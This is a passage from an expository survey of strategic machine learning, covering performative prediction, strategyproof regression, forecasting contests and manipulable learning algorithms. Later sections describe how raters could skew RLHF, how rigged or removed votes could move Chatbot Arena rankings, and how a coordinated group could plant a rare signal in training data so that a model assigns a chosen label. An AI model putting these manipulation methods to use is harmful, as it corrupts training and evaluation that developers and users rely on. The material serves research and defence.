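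Subsidies do not always cause this harm. If the school had started with a cut-off of 140 and kept it there, the same subsidy would have let in all the poorer qualified children whom the school used to reject. Hu and colleagues say that a learner can avoid the harm by classifying people as it did before it offered help, though this may make it less accurate. For example, if the school kept the cut-off at 120 while paying half the price, poorer families would pay half as much, but unqualified children from poorer homes with 81 to 100 books would get in alongside the richer ones.

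### Equal incentives to improve

When effort leads to real improvement, a rule can also encourage that effort more in one group than in another. For example, it may accept equal shares of two groups while giving only one of them a reason to study. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) cites Sura Alhanouti and Parinaz Naghizadeh's finding that forcing equal acceptance rates can widen this gap in incentives.

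Efthymiou and colleagues propose directly limiting the difference in effort between groups. An outside body, such as a regulator, decides which features people should improve and how to measure this difference. The learner sets a limit on the difference and picks the best rule within it. In their model, groups may differ in how hard it is for them to change their features. They may also differ in what they know about the rule, because people infer it from the results of others in their own group.

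They tested the effect on accuracy with a standard US census dataset, comparing groups by age, country and education, and simulating how people would respond. Limiting the gap reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features that the outside body wanted people to improve.

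## Retraining on data the model has changed

Most of the methods so far depend on knowing what respondents want or what they can change. Many organisations know neither. They deploy a model, notice its predictions getting worse, and retrain it on newer data. If the model changed the data, the retrained model will change them again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop mathematically in terms of how the data shift with the model, leaving out people's reasons.

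A model's predictions can change the data even when nobody is gaming the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down the same quick road that the road becomes slow. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help those students graduate, which would make the predictions wrong.

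Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will come true even after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so by continuity the two must be equal for at least one forecast. This argument shows that such a forecast exists but not how to find it.

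### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $z$ an example with features and an outcome. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each $\theta$, the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that appear once that model is in use. Strategic classification is the special case in which $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ comes from people's best responses. Podimata notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, whereas other models of incentives use people's utility functions.

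The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ has the lowest loss of all models on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ itself produces:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

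The data change with each candidate model in the first formula but stay fixed in the second. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an optimal model to a Stackelberg leader's choice and a stable model to a Nash equilibrium.

A simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a video platform predicts the chance $p$ that a visitor will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently when $p$ is higher. The true chance is $0.6 + 0.2p$, and the loss is the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome (1 if the visitor watches, 0 if not). The stable prediction is 0.75, because visitors then watch 75% of the time. Its loss is 0.1875. If the platform predicts 0.833 instead, visitors watch about 77% of the time, so the prediction is too high. But the loss falls to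 0.1833, because visitors' behaviour is slightly more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by changing behaviour steering, as opposed to learning. A platform that only retrained would correct the overestimate and return to 0.75.

### When retraining settles down

Let $\text{loss}(\theta' \mid \theta)$ be the expected loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that $\theta$ produces. Retraining in its simplest form fits each new model to the data produced by the last one:

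$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\, \text{loss}(\theta' \mid \theta_t).$$

If the video platform starts with a prediction of 0.5, its next three predictions are 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748. Each round of retraining cuts the distance to 0.75 by a factor of five.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The three symbols have the following meanings:

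- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that examples would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when an example moves by one unit.
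- The strong convexity constant $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the loss on the two sets of data differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the lowest points of the two losses are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma = \rho d$ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$. For the video platform, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so $\rho$ is 0.2. When $\rho$ is 0.5, ten rounds are enough to reduce the distance by a factor of 1,000, but when $\rho$ is 0.99 it can take nearly 700.

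The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. If the loss is linear, for example, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. A learner can raise $\gamma$ by penalising large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful solutions.

When the data respond only weakly to the model, a stable model is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes as an example moves.

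Another experiment used 18,357 real credit records and simulated applicants who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A variant that adjusts the model only slightly each time also settled when responses were weak, although none of the settings met the condition that guarantees this. Retraining can therefore settle even when the condition is not met.

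### A loop that never settles

Suppose a navigation app publishes a prediction of a road's congestion on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). If the prediction exceeds 1/2, every driver avoids the road and it stays empty. Otherwise every driver takes it and it jams. If the app predicts 1, the road stays empty, and retraining on that outcome changes the prediction to 0. The road then jams, and retraining changes the prediction back to 1, so the prediction alternates indefinitely.

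This example adds drivers to a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues. No stable model exists, because a stable prediction would have to equal the outcome it produces. The optimal prediction is 1/2, with a squared loss of 1/4, but retraining would change it to 1 because the road always jams when the prediction is 1/2.

The jump at 1/2 causes the problem. A tiny change in the prediction there reverses the outcome, so no finite $\varepsilon$ describes the response. Jumps are likely wherever people act on a cut-off. If a school helps only students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, two students with predictions of 59% and 61% may have quite different prospects.

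If the response has a finite sensitivity, the loss is convex and the parameters have a limited range, a stable model always exists, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once $\rho$ is slightly above 1, finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The problem stays hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. If the learner wants to get within 0.001 of stability, for example, the hard cases include some with $\rho$ no higher than 1.07.

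A better retraining schedule would not solve this, because the same paper shows that any method that learns about the response only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. But these are worst-case results, and the proofs use responses that need not come from people gaming a classifier. It is still unknown whether stable rules are hard to find in Hardt and colleagues' original model.

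### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the learner choose its model at random. The learner draws $\theta$ from a mixture $\mu$, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model $\theta'$ would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}[\text{loss}(\theta \mid \theta)] \;\leq\; \min_{\theta'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}[\text{loss}(\theta' \mid \theta)].$$

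The learner can find such a mixture by running any no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds, deploying a model in each round, and then giving all $T$ models equal weight. On average over the data drawn, the mixture is within $R(T)/T$ of exact stability, where $R(T)$ is the algorithm's external regret over the $T$ rounds. The theorem holds however people respond, provided that losses are bounded and the algorithm is deterministic.

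The proof is short because external regret and stability both compare the learner's loss with that of the best single model on the same data. Regret uses the examples that happened to arrive, while stability uses averages over each distribution, but these differences cancel out on average. No-regret guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model, so they cover any response. External regret is usually limited by holding people's behaviour fixed when comparing models, but this isn't a problem here because stability does the same.

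In the navigation example, a suitable algorithm predicts the average of all past outcomes. It still retrains, but on the whole history instead of the latest round. If the app starts at 1/2, the first six rounds go as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| **Outcome** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction is exactly 1/2 in odd rounds and $1/2 + 1/(2(t-1))$ in each even round $t$. In the long run, the mixture has half its weight on 1/2 and half just above it. The road then jams half the time, so the best single prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture's average loss is about 0.002 higher than that. Putting all the weight on 1/2 would not be stable, because the road would then jam every time.

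Each round requires a new deployment, which can be expensive. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example, the error for convex losses shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ deployments, so cutting it from 1% to 0.01% takes 10,000 times as many deployments. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give an algorithm whose number of deployments grows roughly like $d\log(1/\text{error})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so the same improvement takes only about twice as many. They prove that no method can do much better when the learner wants high accuracy. This algorithm also needs a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks.

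The second paper also shows that if $\rho$ is at most 1, the learner can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of all the models in the new algorithm's mixture. The learner therefore has to randomise only when the data respond more strongly, with $\rho$ above 1.

The first paper extends the mixture theorem to several learners that affect one another's data, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier guarantees required the learners' combined influence to be weak, which becomes less likely as more learners join. The new guarantee does not require this. A similar result holds when people react to every model they have seen so far, as music listeners may do.

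### What stability leaves out

A guarantee that holds for any response can't ensure much about the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which a stable mixture does about as badly as possible. Suppose the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A mixture with half its weight on 50% and half on a forecast just above it is again almost exactly stable. The event happens half the time, as forecast, and no other forecast would do better on those data.

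The mixture's squared loss is about 0.25. But if the learner forecast 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01. Forecasting 100% would do equally well. The learner would not discover this from its data, which only cover forecasts of about 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. In the navigation example, by contrast, the stable mixture can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, so a stable model can be nearly optimal or far from it.

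Even an optimal model may be bad for the people it describes. If the event in Perdomo's example is that a student graduates, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but 1% of students graduate under the first and 99% under the second. The learner could instead choose a loss that counts only how many students fail to graduate. All models would then have the same loss on any fixed set of data, so every model would be stable and only optimality would distinguish between them.

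The distribution map also leaves out the effort and money people put into changing their data. Two populations could put in very different amounts and still produce identical data, so a model's social burden cannot be calculated from the map alone.

### Searching for an optimal model

A learner can test whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and checking whether any other model does better on the same data. There is no such test for optimality, because data collected under one model do not generally show what would happen under another.

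One approach is to deploy slightly different versions of a model, see which has the lowest performative risk and move in that direction. This works well if the performative risk is bowl-shaped, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that it can be dome-shaped even when $\rho$ is below 1. If the shape is more irregular, the search may stop at a model that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall. In strategic classification, Anagnostides and colleagues found that it can be hard to reach even a rule that can't be improved by changing a single decision.

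Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a 2022 method by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner that searches more widely. After deploying $\theta$, the learner can calculate the loss that any other model $\theta'$ would have had on the same data. The performative risk of $\theta'$ differs from this loss by at most $L\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two models. If the lowest risk in that range is still higher than one the learner has already achieved, the learner can rule out $\theta'$ without deploying it. The method aims for low Stackelberg regret, which is the total performative risk of the deployed models minus that of using the optimal model throughout. It works only if the learner knows an upper bound on how sensitive the data are to the deployed model.

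A learner can also estimate the distribution map and then compute the best model for it. Björkegren and colleagues did something like this in Kenya, but they needed a model of how hard it was for people to change each behaviour, the kind of detail performative prediction was designed to leave out.

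## Training data supplied by people with a stake in the result

Respondents can also mislead a learner before it publishes anything, by misstating the outcomes it learns from. The clothing chain Zara forecast demand partly from its store managers' requests for stock. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that managers often inflated these requests when popular items were scarce. Academics surveyed about universities, an example from the 2017 workshop, have a similar motive. In strategic classification people alter their features, but here only the label is private. The features are public and accurate, since everyone knows which shop or university a report concerns.

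### The mean and the median

Suppose three people must settle on one number, and each wants it as close as possible to their own true value. The values are 2, 4 and 9. If the learner takes the mean of honest reports, the result is 5. The third person can do better by reporting 21, which raises the mean to 9, her true value.

If the learner takes the median, the result is 4 whether she honestly reports 9 or exaggerates to 21. She could change it only by reporting less than 4, which would move it further from 9. The first person can only move the median up, away from 2, and the second already has the result he wants.

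A procedure $f$ is truthful, or strategyproof, if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If person $i$ has true value $y_i$ and the others report $y_{-i}$, this means that for every possible false report $t$,

$$|f(y_i, y_{-i}) - y_i| \;\leq\; |f(t, y_{-i}) - y_i|.$$

The median meets this condition without payments or any check on the reports. The mean doesn't meet it, but can still give a reasonable result when people report strategically. If reports must lie between 0 and 10, the three people are in equilibrium when they report 0, 2 and 10, which gives a mean of 4, the same as the median of their honest reports. But the second person has to work out what the other two will report before choosing 2.

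Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that ignores all reports is truthful, but combining it with accuracy is difficult. The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, which in this example is 26 for the mean and 29 for the median. If 51 people have the value 0 and 49 have the value 1, the median is 0 and its sum of squared errors is 49, almost twice the mean's 25. The median's sum is never more than twice the mean's.

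### Fitting a line to interested reports

In regression, person $i$ has public features $x_i$ and wants the prediction $x_i^\top\beta$ to be close to their private label $y_i$. People can manipulate ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, in the same way as the mean. Huang and colleagues credit Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia with proving in 2010 that minimising the sum of absolute errors is truthful when each person supplies one data point.

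The reason is much the same as for the median. If someone's point lies above the fitted line, moving it further up adds the same amount to the error of every line that passes below the true point, so the best line doesn't move. If they instead report a point below the line, they can only pull the line down, away from the true value. In a laboratory study that Huang and colleagues cite, participants misreported more under least squares than under a line-fitting method that gives no incentive to misreport.

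Without the restriction to one point per person, people can gain by misreporting their values. Suppose one person holds the values 2, 2 and 9, another holds 9 and 9, and each wants the result to have the lowest total distance from their own values. The median of all five values is 9, which is a total distance of 14 from the first person's values. If that person reports their 9 as a 2, the median falls to 2 and the total distance from their true values falls to 7. The learner can prevent this by giving each person one vote for the number that suits them best, weighting each vote by how many values the person holds, and taking the median of the weighted votes.

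How much accuracy does a truthful regression have to give up? *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) left a wide gap. Its best guarantee for squared error was $n$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of people, while nobody had ruled out a factor of 2. Huang and colleagues closed the gap with a rule that minimises

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,|y_i - x_i^\top\beta|.$$

The leverage $\tau_i$ is how much the least-squares prediction for person $i$ changes when that person's label rises by one. It depends only on the public features, so nobody can influence their own weight. The squared error of this rule is at most $d+1$ times the minimum, where $d$ is the number of coefficients. For a straight line with an intercept and 1,000 people, the guarantee improves from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 3.

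The proof splits the errors of any fitted line into a part that no choice of coefficients can change and a part that the coefficients control. The first part contributes exactly $E$, the minimum squared error. The length of the second part is never more than the weighted sum above. That sum is at most $\sqrt{dE}$ for the least-squares line, because the leverages add up to $d$, and it is no larger for the truthful rule. The second part therefore contributes at most $dE$, which brings the total to at most $(d+1)E$. Huang and colleagues also proved that no truthful rule can guarantee a factor below $d+1$, even if it draws at random from a set of truthful rules.

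A weaker kind of truthfulness allows more accuracy. If people care about their average absolute error, the learner can use a lottery to pick about half as many people as there are coefficients, fit their reports exactly, and use the remaining freedom to minimise squared error for everyone. This lowers the factor from 3 to 1.5 for a straight line, and from 11 to about 1.83 with ten coefficients. But if people care about their average squared error, no such lottery improves on $d+1$. A learner who uses a lottery therefore has to know how people feel about risk, which the deterministic rule doesn't require.

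### Forecasting contests

Forecasters have private beliefs instead of private labels. The usual score for a forecast $q$ of an event is $S(q,y) = 1-(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who wants the highest average score should report exactly what she believes. A prize for the highest score removes this incentive to report truthfully.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example with one event that has a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob scores 0.99 if the event occurs, and Charlie scores 0.99 if it doesn't. Alice scores 0.75 either way, so she can never win even though her forecast is the best. If she reports 1 instead, she beats Bob whenever the event occurs and wins half the time. In 2017, the data-science site Kaggle ran a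 contest to predict US college basketball games, and the winner admitted skewing his forecasts.

An earlier remedy by Jens Witkowski and others awards one point per event by lottery. Each of the $n$ forecasters has a $1/n$ chance of getting the point, raised or lowered according to how their score compares with the others' average. Whoever collects the most points wins, and honesty is the best strategy under these rules. But with 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance of each point, so it takes many events for skill to outweigh luck. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events needed grows in proportion to $n \log n$.

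Their own remedy, a highlight of the 2021 workshop in NeurIPS's programme, uses a standard no-regret algorithm called multiplicative weights. It draws the winner at random, with

$$\Pr[i \text{ wins}] = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_t S(q_{it}, y_t)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\eta \sum_t S(q_{jt}, y_t)\big)}.$$

When $\eta$ is small, a forecaster's chance of winning changes almost in proportion to their score on each event, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the average score. Any forecast more than $4\eta$ away from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other forecast, whatever the rivals do. Over many events, small differences in score add up, and the draw increasingly favours the best forecasters.

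If $\eta = \epsilon/40$ and there are at least $200\ln(2n/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ events, the winner's accuracy is within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of events grows with $\log n$, as it would if everyone were honest, and Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number needed by at most a constant factor. That constant is large, however. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. For that many forecasters, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% certainty, the formula gives about 196,000 events, while their best bound for the lottery is 2.3 million. If everyone were honest, picking the highest score would need only about 1,800. These figures are upper bounds on the number of events needed, so the new method may work with fewer, but the theorem does not show that it would have worked for Kaggle.

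### Raters of language models

Companies train language models partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers. The company fits a score that predicts their choices, then trains the model to give answers that score highly. A rater with political or commercial aims could use their ratings to steer the model.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater could gain by misrepresenting her preferences when the learner estimates each rater's preferences and maximises their sum. Suppose one rater values only conciseness and another only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 units of conciseness and no warmth. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as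 much as she likes conciseness, A's total falls to 0.5 and the model learns to give B. Her own payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero. In the worst case, a single rater can eliminate nearly all the benefit by feigning a strong preference about something that no rater cares about.

A truthful method can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, no truthful method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a truthful deterministic rule with three or more possible results must always follow the same voter. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value one further answer at 0.99. Following a single rater yields a total of 1, while the shared second choice yields 9.9. Choosing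 the rater at random also yields 1.

To get round this, they estimate how much each rater values each quality and take the median for each quality separately, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Some gain remains because estimation error can turn a median just above zero into a negative one.

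This works only if the model can adjust each quality independently of the others, which rules out the example above, where more warmth meant less conciseness. The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If six raters in ten mildly like jokes and four detest them, the median comes out in favour of jokes however many raters there are, even though the average does not. The paper proves its results as theorems but does not test them on real raters.

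*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools all ratings without recording who gave them. If the model faces the same kinds of question in use as in training, it affects people's welfare as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied her choice. A rater who might be picked has no reason to choose the answer she likes less, so pooled RLHF is truthful when raters always choose the answer they prefer.

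Real choices are less consistent. A rater who slightly prefers one answer may choose it only 60% of the time, and would gain by choosing it every time. The result also requires the model to vary its answers in proportion to the ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pooled ratings in effect rank answers by how often they beat others, as the Borda count voting rule does. If the model always gives the top-ranked answer, a rater who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by voting for C over B.

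Copying a random rater can be very bad for a minority with strong views if the majority mildly disagrees, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to the proportion of welfare that can be lost. They then estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language-model answers, and did the same for data on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. The worst case did not occur in any of the four datasets, and the truthful rule lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. Some of the language-model raters would still have been worse off than with a model that chose at random. The calculation treats every choice as honest, so it estimates the welfare lost by using a truthful rule but not how often raters lie.

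### Votes in public model rankings

Votes also determine the public rankings of language models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site then fits a score to each model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A high rank is good publicity, so the models' makers have a stake in the votes.

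An attacker who voted only for one model would make slow progress, because each model appears in about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that also uses votes between other models. All the scores are fitted together, so these votes affect the target's rank too, for example by lowering a close rival. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank. The attacker first has to identify the anonymous models from their answers, which the researchers did with a trained classifier. They did not try the attack on the live site, where vote limits and checks for unusual patterns might have stopped it.

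The top of the ranking can depend on even fewer votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed which model came first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) had already shown that deleting 0.003% of votes could change the top of a ranking. The numbers are this small partly because the leading models are nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be statistically clear, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets. Randomly chosen changes hardly affected the overall order.

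The best-documented distortion of the Arena came from the companies that submit models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be expected to be about two standard deviations above the true level. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from selection is real. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, and they disclose this.

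### Asking people to explore

One example in the 2017 workshop's agenda is a navigation app that needs a driver who is willing to try an uncertain road. The app can't order anyone to take it, but it has information from earlier drivers and can control how much of that information drivers see.

Suppose that this month the usual road takes either 30 or 50 minutes and a side road takes either 25 or 65, with equal probability in each case. The first driver takes the usual road, which has the lower average, and the app records the time. If it was 50 minutes, the app recommends the side road to the second driver, because the side road's average of 45 is better. If it was 30, a driver who knew this would never try the side road, although it might save every later driver five minutes.

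The app can recommend the side road in this case too, with probability $q$, without telling the driver why. A driver who gets this recommendation saves 5 minutes on average if the usual road is slow and loses 15 if it is fast, so following it is worthwhile if $5 \geq 15q$, or $q \leq 1/3$. The third driver has more reason to trust the app, because its advice may be based on the second driver's trip along the side road. The app can therefore send the third driver down that road whenever the second did not try it, and after that it has travel times for both roads.

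Yishay Mansour, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Vasilis Syrgkanis proved in 2015 that this idea works with any standard algorithm for exploring a fixed set of options. It increases regret only by a constant factor, which depends on people's initial beliefs. Those beliefs must allow some chance that early data will favour each option, since otherwise no advice could persuade anyone to try that option. Drivers must also believe that the app follows its announced policy and be unable to see one another's times.

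### Groups that coordinate their data

One person's data rarely affect a model trained on millions of examples, but a group can agree on what to submit. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic analysed this kind of coordination in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In one strategy, members of a group add a rare signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a CV, and pair it with the label they want. The group succeeds if the trained model gives that label to people who use the signal.

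Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data and $\xi$ the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. A learner that fits the data perfectly gives the wanted label at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

of the time. The group has to outnumber only the other people whose data contain the signal. If one ordinary CV in 10,000 contains it, a group that supplies 1% of the data succeeds at least 99% of the time. A common signal would require a much larger group. In more than 2,000 training runs on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, the results for a language model closely matched the theory, and very small groups could control its predictions.

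The truthful regression rule of Huang and colleagues resists coalitions as well as individuals, because no group can misreport its labels to help one member without hurting another. This protection assumes that features are public and that each member cares only about the prediction for their own data point. A group that plants a signal violates both assumptions, because it changes features as well as labels and its members share the goal of controlling how the model treats anyone who uses the signal.

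## Learning algorithms that an opponent can steer

An opponent who faces the same learner repeatedly can do more than a group that plants a signal in training data once, because she can give up some payoff now to change how the learner behaves later. For example, a search engine that sells advertising space to a bidding program can vary its prices thousands of times while the program adjusts its bids.

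Suppose this opponent, the leader, knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's algorithm. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under a mild condition on the game she can get almost the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. She plays the same randomised strategy every round, chosen so that the response she wants is the learner's only best response. Any other response would add to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner must choose the one she wants in nearly every round. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, she does this by playing Down slightly more than half the time.

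This guarantee applies to a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret learners gets strictly less than the Stackelberg value. It also proves a modified guarantee that allows for correlation between the learners' responses.

A leader may get more than the Stackelberg value by changing strategy over time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

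### Beating the Stackelberg value

Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose record so far is clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_{a,t}$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned over the first $t$ rounds. An algorithm is mean-based if there is some $\gamma$, shrinking to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, such that it plays $a$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever

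$$\sigma_{a,t} < \sigma_{b,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other action $b$. Multiplicative weights, which Frongillo and colleagues used to pick contest winners, is one example.

Deng and colleagues showed that mean-based algorithms are manipulable, and Hartline presents their proof using the following game. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

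| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down against Right, which gives her a payoff of 2, but the learner's best response to Down is Mid. If she commits to playing Up with probability $p$, the learner expects $1.01p - 1$ from Left, $1 - 2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right.

| Chance of Up | Learner's best response | Leader's payoff |
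|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/2** | Mid | −2 |
| **Between 1/2 and 0.99** | Right | $2 - 4p$, which is negative |
| **Above 0.99** | Left | 0 |

At exactly 1/2, the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and the leader gets 0 if the learner chooses Right. No fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0, so her Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and she plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The totals develop as follows.

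| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| **505** | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| **1,000** | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until Left's total falls to 0 in round 505, and then plays Right. Mid would now be the better choice, but it did so badly in the first half that its total takes the whole second half to recover. The leader earns nothing for 505 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 495, for an average of 0.99. Multiplicative weights would switch more gradually, but in a long enough game the leader would still earn about 1 per round.

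The learner earns a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, is zero.

### Swap regret

A stricter yardstick would have revealed the problem. Swap regret is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it used it, with another:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\pi(a_t), b_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t),$$

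where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner 1 in each of 495 rounds. Its swap regret is therefore 495, or almost half a point per round.

A learner with no swap regret per round would not have been steered this way. It compares each action with the alternatives only on the rounds in which it played that action, so Mid's losses in the first half affect only the comparison with Left. Once the learner starts playing Right, Mid does better than Right by 1 in every new round. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the leader gets −2.

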